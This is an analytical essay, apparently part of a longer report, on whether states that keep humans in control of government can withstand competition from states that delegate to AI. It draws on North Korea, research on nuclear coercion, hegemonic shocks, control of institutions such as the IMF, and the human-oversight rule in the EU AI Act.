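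If North and South Korea had about the same income per head around 1967, the South's has since grown nearly 6 percentage points a year faster than the North's. That gap is about twice the one in the worked model, and it has lasted much longer than 25 years.

| State that fell behind | Gap in growth, percentage points a year | Output relative to the rival's, start and end | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
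| B in the worked model, over 25 years | 3 | 100%, 48% | survives by assumption |
| Soviet Union against the United States, 1973–1990 | about 1.3 | 43%, 34% | broke up in 1991 |
| North Korea against South Korea, per head, about 1967–2025 | almost 6 | 100%, 3.6% | survives |

The Soviet Union fell behind less than North Korea did, but it was the Soviet Union that disappeared. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they count against any simple version of premise 2, in which the size of a state's disadvantage determines whether it survives.

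### How the regime survived

North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, after some forty years of being poorer than the South, so nuclear weapons cannot explain most of its survival. It has had a defence treaty with China since 1961, and its artillery could hit Seoul, a danger that worried the Clinton administration when it considered bombing the North's main reactor site in 1994. Since 2006 nuclear weapons have made an invasion still less attractive. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) finds a similar effect in crises between 1945 and 2000. The opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained in using violence, although such states faced crises about as often as others.

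Nuclear weapons do not protect a ruler from the ruler's own people. Daniel Byman and Jennifer Lind (2010) attributed the North Korean regime's internal survival to its control of information, its use of force, and the privileges it gives officers and officials who might otherwise plot against it. In 2020 North Korea introduced a law that allows execution for distributing South Korean films and dramas. Gorbachev, by contrast, relaxed censorship and, in 1988, stopped jamming Western radio stations. The North Korean leadership seems to have understood that its citizens might respond to the South's success as East Germans responded to West Germany's.

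North Koreans have suffered greatly as a result. Jones cites a World Food Programme estimate that 10.7 million people, about 40% of the population, are undernourished. A country that fell behind because it kept officials in charge of AI would presumably have no reason to starve anyone, so North Korea is a poor guide to life in state B of the worked model, which keeps getting richer. It is still good evidence that a state can fall very far behind without being conquered or collapsing.

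### What North Korea's weapons bring

The regime's weapons have brought it attention. Kim Jong Un met President Trump in Singapore in 2018 and in Hanoi in 2019. No leader of another country with so small an economy could have expected such meetings. The Hanoi meeting ended without an agreement, and the sanctions that Kim wanted lifted stayed in place. In 2025 North Korea exported goods worth $470 million, according to NK Insider, or about $18 per person. Its top exports were feathers, wigs, toys and sporting goods.

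Kim has lately gained more from selling military help than from making nuclear threats. North Korea and Russia signed a partnership treaty in June 2024, and the Korea Times reports that Kim then sent around 15,000 combat troops to support Russia's war in Ukraine. Arms production for Russia and rising trade with China have contributed to North Korea's recent growth. Some of this gain is real influence, since the troops fought in a European war. But the help was valuable mainly because Russia, a much larger state, needed shells and soldiers, and that need could end.

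The weapons have been more useful for refusing demands. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), two scholars connected with the Carnegie Endowment note that North Korea resists coercion even though the United States and South Korea together are about a thousand times richer. Winter-Levy says there is a limit to what a strong state can demand of a nuclear-armed one. America's economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but American leaders cannot push too hard on issues such as Russia's territory or its regime's survival, because a desperate government might escalate.

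A government could put human control of the state on that list. If so, nuclear weapons would help it reject an ultimatum to delegate. They would not help much against customers who prefer a rival's products or engineers who emigrate, because nobody is making a demand the government could refuse.

### Nuclear weapons and coercive threats

North Korea might be an exception, because few nuclear states are so poor or so isolated. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) tested more broadly whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way. They examined 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which a state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. A deterrent threat instead tells the other side to leave things as they are. Counting joint threats separately gives 242 pairs of challenger and target, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of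 them.

A threat counts as a success if the target met every demand before the challenger used force. The ultimatum that preceded the 1991 Gulf War therefore counts as a failure, because Iraq ignored the demand to leave Kuwait and the coalition had to fight.

| Comparison | Nuclear-armed challengers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% (non-nuclear challengers) |
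| Threats that succeeded, target without nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other pairs) |
| Chance of success with other factors held constant | 29% | 41% (non-nuclear challengers) |
| The same, target without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% (non-nuclear challengers) |
| Challenger made a show of force | 78% | 74% (non-nuclear challengers) |
| Demand concerned territory or leadership | 51% | 72% (non-nuclear challengers) |

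The difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers is no longer statistically significant once the model controls for conventional strength, past conflict and the stakes, so it does not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. But Sechser and Fuhrmann also found no advantage for nuclear challengers, even when they counted warheads or treated partial compliance as success.

They explain this by what challengers usually want. Nuclear weapons can destroy a city, but they cannot take one intact, free hostages or find a fugitive. Using nuclear weapons would also turn much of the world against the challenger, and the issue in dispute is seldom important enough to justify that. North Korea had no nuclear weapons when it captured the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, yet it rejected an American demand to release the ship. South Africa, which had a small secret arsenal in the 1980s,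 repeatedly threatened its neighbours but failed to stop them from helping the African National Congress.

Only ten of the successful threats came from nuclear-armed states, and these belong to just seven crises because states sometimes made threats jointly. Only two of those crises, over Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962, involved hints of a nuclear attack, and Sechser and Fuhrmann consider the role of nuclear weapons ambiguous even in those two.

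Matthew Kroenig used another dataset, the International Crisis Behavior project, and found instead that the state with more warheads tends to win crises. He defended the result on the blog Duck of Minerva by pointing out that it holds even when the comparison is limited to nuclear-armed states. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of the observations in that dataset contain no coercive threat. For instance, it counts the 1964 hostage crisis in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing of Moscow. Their own definition seems better suited to testing whether threats work.

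A harder problem is that success rates don't account for how much states demand. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives the example of strong states that demand 90% of whatever is in dispute and weak states that demand 30%. If targets accept half the demands in each group, both groups have the same success rate, but the strong states gain three times as much on average. Sechser and Fuhrmann can partly answer this, because nuclear-armed states made fewer demands over territory or leadership than other states did. But this is a crude measure of ambition, since one demand for territory can be far larger than another.

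States also choose which crises to enter. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser argue that a government which knows its opponent's arsenal can give way early or avoid the dispute, so the crises that still occur are between well-matched states and their arsenals don't predict the winner. Downes and Glaser expect nuclear strength to matter when a threat surprises its target. An earlier draft of the paper, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%. Kyle Beardsley writes in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could bias estimates of the weapons' effects.

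Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to account for choices of this kind with a model that jointly estimates whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat works, and the result hardly changed. With only 49 nuclear-armed challengers, a modest advantage could still go undetected, though a large and general one probably could not.

### Nuclear weapons and diplomatic standing

Influence includes diplomatic status as well as success in confrontations. In *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, Gartzke and Jo (2009) asked whether nuclear weapons raise a state's diplomatic status and whether they make it fight more or less often. A country with dangerous neighbours is more likely both to want a bomb and to get into disputes, so simply comparing states with and without the weapons would not isolate their effect. Gartzke and Jo therefore used instrumental variables. They predicted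 which states would acquire the weapons, using factors that should affect conflict only through the decision to acquire them, then estimated the weapons' effects from those predictions.

Gartzke and Jo found that nuclear weapons raise diplomatic status but have little effect on whether states fight. In their main estimate for diplomatic recognition by other states, the coefficient on nuclear weapons is 0.168, about five times its standard error of 0.033. A later team reran the analysis with the original data and code and got exactly the same figure. This rules out a calculation error, but the instruments may still have been poorly chosen.

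Diplomatic recognition is also a limited kind of influence. An embassy gives a government someone to talk to, and in the nineteenth century the lack of one often preceded conquest. But an embassy does not make the host's economy larger or its institutions more attractive. North Korea established most of its diplomatic relations before it tested a nuclear bomb, and hardly any government uses it as a model.

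The direction of the effect depends partly on a state's ambitions. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, suggest that states expand their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons. A state with interests in more places will send more diplomats and appear in more disputes, whether or not it gets what it wants. The Soviet Union had interests on every continent by 1980, and these were among the expenses it could no longer afford.

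### Assadi on defensive advantage

If nuclear weapons mostly provide safety, how much is that safety worth to a state that is falling behind others? Assadi considers this question for humanity as a whole in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is the historical example. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but an acre of crops supported more people than an acre of forest, so farming communities won the fights over land.

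Assadi gives three conditions, any one of which could prevent such a future:

- A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that people do not want.
- States could coordinate closely enough to hold one another back without such a government.
- Defence could be so much easier than attack that each society could ignore its competitors.

Assadi thinks it difficult to see how humanity could choose its future if there were no world government, coordination failed and defence had no strong advantage. If we go further and assume it could not, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance of all three happening together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance of no world government, an 80% chance that coordination then fails, and a 70% chance that defence then has no strong advantage. The combined chance is about 50%. To dismiss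 the danger, one has to be very confident that there will be a world government, successful coordination or a strong advantage for defence.

Nuclear protection looks like a present-day example of the third condition. Assadi gives an older one. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from most good land on the continents, but before the early modern period they lacked the ships to reach some remote islands. This may be why the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life, and some of them still live by hunting and gathering.

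Britain established a permanent penal settlement in the Andaman Islands in 1858, and disease and violence reduced the Great Andamanese from several thousand to a few dozen. The Sentinelese, who live on a separate small island, have driven off most visitors with arrows, but they could not drive off a navy. They remain undisturbed mainly because India forbids anyone to approach. Distance protected all the islanders until people elsewhere built better ships, and the islanders had no influence over whether or when that happened.

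Assadi argues that competitive pressure may lose its force if a society can ignore its competitors "without ceding the opportunity to determine what will happen in the future". The Andamanese did not meet this condition, though they had almost no way of knowing this. North Korea meets it only in part. It has kept control of its own politics and built missiles that other governments have to take into account, but others decide almost everything about the world economy in which it trades, and its growth depends heavily on Russian and Chinese decisions.

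Whether a state such as B meets the condition depends partly on money. Suppose B's deterrent costs 1% of its output at the start, and the cost grows as fast as A's economy because A spends more each year on finding submarines and B has to spend more on hiding them. The deterrent would cost B about 2% of its output after 25 years, 4% after 50 and 18% after a century, slightly more than the CIA's estimate of the whole Soviet military burden in the mid-1980s. If hiding stays much cheaper than finding, the cost might never become a problem. (Whether AI could defeat a deterrent at any price is a separate question.) If the cost does keep pace with A's economy, differential influence eventually brings back the danger of elimination, but only after several generations.

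Assadi mentions another strategy, in which a group competes hard until it is safe and then pursues its own values. This would suit a state that disliked some kinds of competition but could stop them later. It works badly for delegation, because a government that delegated until it was safe might find that nobody still had the power to end the arrangement.

### Whether survival is enough

Proponents of the competitive-displacement argument could say that a state's survival without influence supports their argument, since the state would live in a world shaped by states that delegate. This is right if the argument is about the world as a whole. North Korea's survival has done nothing to spread its system, and a human-run state with 2% of world output would do little to keep the rest of the world under human control.

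The survival of nuclear states rebuts much of the argument when it is about what a particular government must do. Leaders who are told to delegate or perish can point out that states with nuclear weapons have not perished by conquest, and that even a wide economic gap takes decades to make a large state small. In those decades they may learn whether delegation works as well as its supporters expect. They would also keep enough influence to bargain over common rules, which is Assadi's second condition and probably a better use of the time than isolation.

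The Soviet example is more worrying for such a government. Gorbachev and many of the people around him stopped believing that their system was worth the sacrifices it required, even though they faced no invasion and their country's relative output had fallen only a little. North Korea avoided that outcome partly by preventing its people from comparing their lives with those of South Koreans. A state that kept humans in control for its citizens' sake would have to let them make that comparison, read the other side's news and emigrate if they wished. It would therefore have to keep persuading them, as the gap grew, that governing themselves was worth being poorer than their neighbours.

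## How leading powers spread their institutions in the twentieth century

The Soviet collapse changed governments far outside the Soviet Union. In 1991 the long-serving presidents of Benin and Zambia lost competitive elections. Within a few years most one-party states in Africa had legalised opposition parties, although no foreign army forced them to. A great power's sudden rise or fall may therefore spread institutions much faster than the gradual growth in the worked model does.

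The political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues in *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) and the book *Aftershocks* (2017) that waves of domestic change follow hegemonic shocks, which are abrupt shifts in power among the leading states. After a shock, the rising power's political system spreads and the declining power's retreats. Gunitsky explains the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism this way, largely without reference to the merits of each system.

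### Coercion, inducement and emulation

A shock can spread institutions by making coercion and inducement easier. A great war leaves the victor's armies in place and makes occupation cheaper and more legitimate than usual. The Soviet Union imposed communist governments on Eastern Europe in this way in the late 1940s. Inducement becomes easier when a rising power can quickly expand its trade and aid. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave Western Europe some $13 billion from 1948 and encouraged its governments to keep communists out.

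A shock such as a world war or a depression makes states more likely to copy one another's institutions, because it tests many systems at once, in public, and shows how well each performs. In normal times every government praises its own system, and outsiders can't easily tell which claims are true. After the democracies won the First World War, more than a dozen new European states adopted parliaments, civil liberties and universal suffrage, though the United States did little to promote democracy abroad.

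This partly answers Sharman's objection that states seldom get clear feedback about what works, but the feedback may mislead them. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Gunitsky's book, the reviewer Kyle Lascurettes points out that Germany never overtook the United States in the 1930s. Still, foreigners admired Germany's recovery and blamed the Depression on the American system. Much of that recovery depended on rearmament, which would have been a poor model for a country that did not intend to fight.

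### How large the waves were

Gunitsky measured power with the same index of six resources as Milner and Solstad. The statistical tests cover 1900 to 2000 and relate changes in a leading state's share of power to how democratic other countries were a year later, on a scale from −10 to 10. The tests account for each country's income, neighbours and political history, among other things.

*Robustness Checks*, a supplement to the 2014 article, gives separate estimates for three powers. A positive number in the table means that other countries were more democratic after that power gained strength. Standard errors are in brackets.

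| Power whose share changed | Change over one year | Average yearly change over five years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.1 (0.3) | 11.7 (1.8) |
| Nazi Germany | −6.0 (4.2) | −31.1 (12.5) |
| Soviet Union | −4.5 (1.1) | −23.7 (4.4) |

(The one-year estimates also account for each country's previous democracy score, which makes them smaller.)

The estimated effects have the signs Gunitsky predicts, but they are modest. If the American share rose by two percentage points a year for five years, the average country's score would be about 0.23 points higher, roughly the same change as if one country in forty moved up ten points and the others stayed the same. In the worked model, A's share grows by only about 0.7 percentage points a year at first, which would correspond to a rise of less than a tenth of a point in the average score.

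The German estimate is the weakest, since it relies on only about 520 observations and is not statistically significant in the one-year version. The outcome measured is also the level of democracy, so a country that turned fascist can look the same in the data as one that fell under an ordinary dictator. As in Milner and Solstad's study, the American estimates have far fewer separate values for power (about a hundred) than observations (about 7,000). Replacing the index with economic output gives similar results for the United States in five of six versions.

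### Shocks with and without conquest

These estimates combine shocks that involved conquest with shocks that did not.

| Shock | Conquest | System that spread | Main routes | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied victory, 1918 | limited occupation of the losers | democracy | emulation | reversed between the wars |
| Great Depression | none at first | fascism | inducement and emulation, later coercion | military defeat ended it |
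| Allied victory, 1945 | Germany and Japan occupied | democracy and communism | coercion and inducement | democracy lasted in Western Europe and Japan, communism in Eastern Europe until 1989 |
| Soviet collapse, 1989–91 | none | democracy | end of Soviet coercion, inducement, emulation | partly reversed |

We can't isolate the effect of influence in the wave after 1945, because American and Soviet troops occupied so many of the countries that changed their institutions. The fascist wave is better evidence. In 1937 Getúlio Vargas closed Brazil's Congress and issued an authoritarian constitution that borrowed from Poland's, and his government modelled its labour law partly on Fascist Italy's, although no German or Italian army could have reached Brazil. European governments that moved towards fascism, however, often had reason to fear Germany as well as admire it.

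The Soviet collapse was the only one of the four shocks to occur among nuclear powers. Much of the change in Eastern Europe came from the end of coercion, since Gorbachev abandoned the Brezhnev Doctrine, Moscow's claimed right to keep its allies communist by force. Those countries were escaping the results of an earlier conquest. The African cases are better evidence of influence without conquest, but they do not prove that governments were copying the West. In *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring*, Gunitsky (2014) borrows Max Weber's observation that people who open their umbrellas at the same time are usually reacting to the rain, not to one another. African rulers also faced common pressures, because they lost Soviet patronage just as Western donors began to attach democratic conditions to aid.

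Lascurettes also questions the order of events. By the index Gunitsky uses, the Soviet Union was still ahead of the United States in the mid-1980s, and its steepest fall came between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments had begun to disappear. The regime changes may have caused part of the shock. Gunitsky accepts that Soviet reforms may have set off the decline but answers that the decline's effects on other countries resembled those of earlier shocks.

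Influence alone can therefore change many governments within a few years. But it has mostly changed those of small and middle-ranking states, and the competitive-displacement argument depends on its working on great powers. China's one-party system, for example, survived the wave of 1989–91. South Africa did become a democracy, but mainly under pressure from its own majority, and it dismantled its small nuclear arsenal before the 1994 election.

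The theory also requires power to shift abruptly. David Edelstein, another reviewer, suggests that nuclear weapons may make future shifts so gradual that nobody can say who has won. Gunitsky agrees that the argument will not apply to a century without sudden great-power crises. If a state that delegated to AI pulled ahead by a few percentage points a year, there might never be a moment that convinced other states to copy it.

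### Why converts reverted

Many countries that changed in these waves later changed back. Gunitsky compares the process to a stock-market bubble, in which temporary enthusiasm brings in countries that lack the conditions to stay democratic, and gives four reasons why it bursts.

Broad coalitions form to remove a ruler and then split over taxes and jobs. Reformers also see a neighbour succeed and overestimate their own chances. Autocrats learn as well. After Kenneth Kaunda lost Zambia's election in 1991, other African leaders began advising one another on how to hold elections without losing them. Finally, outside powers lose interest, as France soon did in African democracy.

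Outside support for constitutional government was just as brief after 1905. Japan, which had a constitution and a parliament, defeated autocratic Russia that year, and its victory encouraged constitutional movements from Iran to China. France held up a loan to the tsar until he announced reforms, and Britain let Iranian protesters hold sit-ins at its embassy in Tehran. Within a few years, the same powers were lending to the Russian and Chinese governments without the new parliaments' consent and accepting military coups elsewhere.

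Gunitsky observed this kind of reversal only among democracies. Foreign armies ended the fascist wave, and Soviet force kept most communist converts in place. Lascurettes thinks three of the four reasons (all but the split in coalitions) should apply to other systems too. Independence movements overreach in a similar way. Suh, Griffiths and Gunitsky (2025), in *Hegemonic shocks and patterns of secession*, find that great-power shocks set off waves of attempts to secede, but these attempts are no more likely than others to succeed.

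A wave of delegation to AI would probably also bring in governments poorly suited to it. Fewer of them could reverse the decision, so each new shock could increase the number of states that had delegated.

### Entry conditions for NATO and the European Union

Democracy lasted better in central Europe than in Africa after 1989, probably in part because outside pressure continued for longer. Central European governments wanted to join NATO and the European Union, and both organisations set conditions that took years to meet.

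Under NATO's treaty, members can by unanimous agreement invite any European state that can further the treaty's principles and contribute to the security of the North Atlantic area. In a 1995 study of enlargement, the alliance asked applicants to settle ethnic and territorial disputes peacefully and place their armed forces under democratic control. Hungary and Romania signed a treaty on their border and minorities the next year, partly to improve their chances of joining. NATO has grown from 12 members in 1949 to 32.

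NATO set looser conditions for membership during the Cold War, when it needed members more. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found the alliance, and Greece and Turkey both remained members while under military rule. The conditions became stricter after the Soviet threat had receded, so they depended on the leading members' needs as well as their beliefs.

At Copenhagen in 1993, EU leaders required applicants to have stable democratic institutions, a working market economy and the ability to apply all EU law. In 1997 they left Slovakia out of the first round of negotiations because its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, had mistreated opponents and minorities. Mečiar lost power after the 1998 election, and Slovakia joined in 2004. Twelve other countries joined between 2004 and 2013.

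EU membership was the most effective inducement, and the EU offered it without threatening invasion. But the EU had less leverage over a country once it joined. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary weakened the courts and independent media after 2010. The EU could withhold money, but it needed every other member's agreement before it could suspend Hungary's vote.

### Control of financial networks

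A state can also influence others through networks that private companies built for their own purposes, as *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes. International payments pass through a few hubs because banks prefer to connect where most other banks already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and can shut others out. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. American controls on chip exports use a similar chokepoint.

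SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment messages among more than 11,000 financial institutions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained its records to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European rules and reconnected many of them after the 2015 nuclear agreement. When President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks again under American pressure, although European governments wanted the agreement to survive. Britain, France and Germany set up a company, INSTEX, to trade with Iran without using dollars, but it completed one transaction and closed in 2023.

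European companies complied because they needed access to dollars. The United States had not threatened to attack anyone in Europe, and Britain and France have nuclear weapons. In April 2025 the dollar was on one side of 89% of foreign-exchange trades worldwide, and it made up about 57% of governments' currency reserves that year, though the United States produces only about 26% of world output. If American regulators made dollar access depend on automated screening of customers with no human appeal, most foreign banks would probably adopt it, whatever their governments thought.

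Financial control works less well on a government that thinks the issue in dispute is vital. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves and had several Russian banks removed from SWIFT. Russia continued the war and switched much of its trade to the Chinese yuan.

### Gilpin on war and the control of institutions

States that control such institutions can shape others long after their own economic lead has shrunk. The political scientist Robert Gilpin thought that major wars usually transferred this control. His *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) argues that leading states create an international order that suits them, and that economic growth then favours other states while the borders, rules and ranks stay much as they were. The chapter *Hegemonic War and International Change* calls the result a disequilibrium, in which the dominant state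 pays more to preserve the order while the rising state expects to gain more by changing it.

A hegemonic war resolves the disequilibrium. Nearly all the major states are drawn in, and they fight over who will govern the system. The outcome settles how states rank, and the winner can rewrite the rules. In a later article, *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, Gilpin (1988) counts three such wars in modern times: the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the First World War, with the Second as its continuation.

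A declining state could avoid war by making concessions, but Gilpin thinks this is rare because concessions reveal weakness, which leads allies to look for a new protector and rivals to ask for more. Britain is the main exception. In the 1890s it accepted American wishes over Venezuela's border with British Guiana, and in doing so accepted American primacy in the Caribbean. Between 1902 and 1907 it also made an alliance with Japan and settled disputes with France and Russia. But Britain made these concessions to concentrate on Germany, so its peaceful retreat elsewhere helped it prepare for a hegemonic war with Germany.

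Gilpin thought hegemonic war was still possible despite nuclear weapons, because states still feared decline and a small conflict might escalate before anyone could stop it. But the Cold War ended without a great-power war, and Fortmann and Haglund, in *Of ghosts and other spectres*, use its ending to question whether cycles of hegemonic war must continue. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 while NATO and the IMF remained, so in that case a peaceful collapse decided whose institutions survived.

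Other scholars doubt that the old order has to give way. Ikenberry, in *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics*, argues that an order can last if powerful states support it, members think it legitimate and it solves problems for them. In the same volume, David Lake argues that states with a stake in existing rules help preserve them, and Wohlforth that a leading state can use its position to slow its own decline. Nuno Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) holds that American military preponderance could last in a nuclear world, though it would probably bring frequent conflict.

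### Seats on the Security Council

If Gilpin is right and nuclear weapons prevent hegemonic wars, control of institutions should lag further and further behind wealth. The United Nations Security Council fits this prediction closely. The main victors of the Second World War took its five permanent seats in 1945, each with a veto. No country has gained or lost a permanent seat since then. Germany, Japan and India are among the world's six largest economies, but none has a permanent seat.

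Two permanent seats on the UN Security Council have passed from one government to another, but neither went to a different great power. In 1971 the General Assembly transferred China's seat from the government in Taiwan to the one in Beijing, 22 years after the communists won the civil war on the mainland. Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991.

The rules explain much of the delay. Adding a permanent member to the Security Council requires the consent of two-thirds of UN members, including all five that already have a veto. The Council has expanded only once, in 1965, when it gained four temporary seats. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gave Germany a permanent seat on its council in 1926 without another war, so such a change does not require war. But Germany left the League seven years later, after Hitler came to power.

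### China's vote at the IMF

The IMF is a better test, because its votes are meant to reflect members' economic weight and can change by small amounts. Each member has a few basic votes, plus more in proportion to its quota, the money it commits to the fund. The most important decisions need 85% of the total. The United States has had about 16.5% since 2016, enough to block them, as GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* explains. It has a similar position at the World Bank's main lending arm, with 16.05% of the votes in April 2026, according to the bank's *United States* page.

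China's vote has grown, but much more slowly than its economy.

| Year | China's share of world output, at market exchange rates | China's share of IMF votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 4% | 2.2% |
| 2010 | about 9% | 3.7% |
| 2016 | about 15% | 6.1% |
| 2025 | about 17% | 6.1% |

Britain and France together have about 8% of the votes, more than China, although China's economy is about two and a half times the size of theirs combined. The United States also has a smaller share of votes than of output, so the arrangement does not simply favour the richest member. But the United States keeps its veto, which matters more than a few extra percentage points of the vote would.

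The IMF's formula for quotas is based on output, openness to trade and finance, economic variability and reserves. Boston University researchers calculate that applying it in full would raise China's share of the vote from 6.08% to 13.84% and cut America's to 13.99%. Neither country could then block a decision alone. Members instead agreed in 2023 to raise all quotas in proportion, which leaves the American share and veto unchanged, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*.

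Gilpin's claim is therefore too strong for the IMF, since China's vote nearly tripled between 2000 and 2016 without a war. But the last increase, which members agreed to in 2010, took effect only after the US Congress approved it in December 2015, and no increase so far has threatened the American veto. Peaceful change seems possible as long as the leading state keeps control.

Such rules could protect either side in a contest over delegation. Suppose A and B from the worked model were the only members of a fund whose decisions needed 85% of the votes, and votes were exactly proportional to output. B would hold more than 15% of the votes, and so keep its veto, for about 60 years. If reallocating votes also required B's consent, B could keep its veto for as long as it existed. But if the state with the veto were the one that had delegated, its rivals might have to accept its terms long after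 they had caught up.

A state with a veto in one institution cannot stop other states from founding a new one. China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013, when the US Congress had not yet approved the IMF reform, and the bank opened in 2016. China holds just over a quarter of the bank's votes, enough to block decisions that need a 75% majority. Britain, France and Germany joined as founding members, although the United States had urged its allies to stay out.

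## The European Union's AI rules and the pressure of competitiveness

The European Union (EU) can change behavior abroad without offering membership, because companies around the world follow its rules to sell to its 450 million people. In 2024 it adopted the AI Act, which requires human oversight of AI systems in many sensitive uses. In July 2026, days before the oversight rule was first due to apply, the EU postponed it by 12 to 16 months, after nearly two years of argument about whether Europe was falling behind.

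The EU is a useful test of the competitive-displacement argument because Europeans worry about losing to the United States and China in AI, but hardly anyone expects either country to conquer the EU. The test is imperfect because the EU is 27 states rather than one, and only France has nuclear weapons. Several members fear Russia, but Russia has a much smaller economy and does not lead in AI. President Trump has made threats over Greenland, but it is a Danish territory outside the EU.

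### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act regulates AI mostly according to what people use it for. It bans a few uses, leaves most nearly alone and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems are used in sensitive areas. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control among them. The areas also include policing, courts, credit and public benefits. Other high-risk systems are safety parts of products such as lifts and toys.

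Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the person in charge must be able to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily
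- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

If a system identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this rule for police and border work. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to put trained people with real authority in charge of them.

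A government that delegates decisions gives up the power to override and reverse them, so Article 14 comes close to a legal ban on delegation in the areas on the list. But it requires only that officials can overrule the machine, so a benefits office whose staff approved every recommendation within seconds might comply on paper. Even careful reviewers may not judge better than the system, partly because they often cannot tell how it reached its result, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out.

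The list mainly covers decisions about individuals, so it also leaves out much of what a state does. A model that set tax rates for a finance ministry, for example, would probably fall outside it. The Act also excludes systems meant only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so its oversight rule does not apply where rivalry between states is usually most intense. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found similar exclusions in many other countries.

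### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford gave the name "Brussels effect" to the EU's ability to regulate markets beyond its borders, in a 2012 paper and a 2020 book. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this influence non-coercive, since it depends on the size of the market rather than on threats. Bradford gives five conditions for it:

- The market is too large for companies to abandon.
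- Its regulators have the skill and legal power to enforce their rules.
- They choose stricter rules than other governments do.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere. Consumers stay where they are, but capital may not.
- Companies find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for other markets.

If all five conditions hold, companies apply the EU's rules worldwide, which is the de facto Brussels effect. For example, the EU required a common charging port on phones from the end of 2024, and Apple changed the iPhone's port everywhere in 2023. Companies may then ask their own governments to adopt similar laws so that local competitors bear the same costs, which is the de jure effect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses "Brussels effect" more broadly, for any spread of EU regulation, including copying that has nothing to do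 with market forces.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an online lender makes 20% of its sales in the EU, earns a 15% profit on its sales everywhere, and would have to spend 2% of sales on people to review its AI's decisions. If it had to employ reviewers everywhere or leave the EU, it would stay, because its EU profits equal 3% of its worldwide sales and the reviewers would cost 2%. If the EU's share of its sales fell to 10%, those profits would equal only 1.5%, and it would leave. But if the EU's share stayed at 20% and the lender could run a separate EU version for an extra 0.5% of worldwide sales, it would employ reviewers only in the EU, at a total cost of 0.9%.

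Scholars disagree about how easily companies can split AI products in this way. Schwab and colleagues describe one view, that the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, spread because companies had to rebuild their databases and saw no point in keeping a weaker system for other countries, but that an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full paperwork only in Europe. On the opposing view, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, includes safety measures in the model itself, which are expensive to vary by country.

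Human oversight is probably among the easiest requirements to follow in one market and ignore in another. A company might put a stop button in every copy of its software, but each customer has to pay someone to watch the system and press it. A bank outside Europe could buy the same software and employ nobody to check it. The Brussels effect might therefore spread the tools for human oversight much further than the practice of using them.

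### Whether other countries copied the Act

European lawmakers hoped the AI Act would shape rules outside Europe. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* reports that they cited this "Brussels effect" as a reason to pass the Act quickly, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* describes the Act as an intended blueprint for the world.

Other governments have borrowed selectively from the EU's AI Act. Schwab and colleagues compared the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that had no developer of the most advanced models as of July 2026. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which included risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside South Korea, governments took up the Act's high-risk category, but none adopted its category of general-purpose models by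 name. Bills in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria would require AI providers to assess risks, but none had become law.

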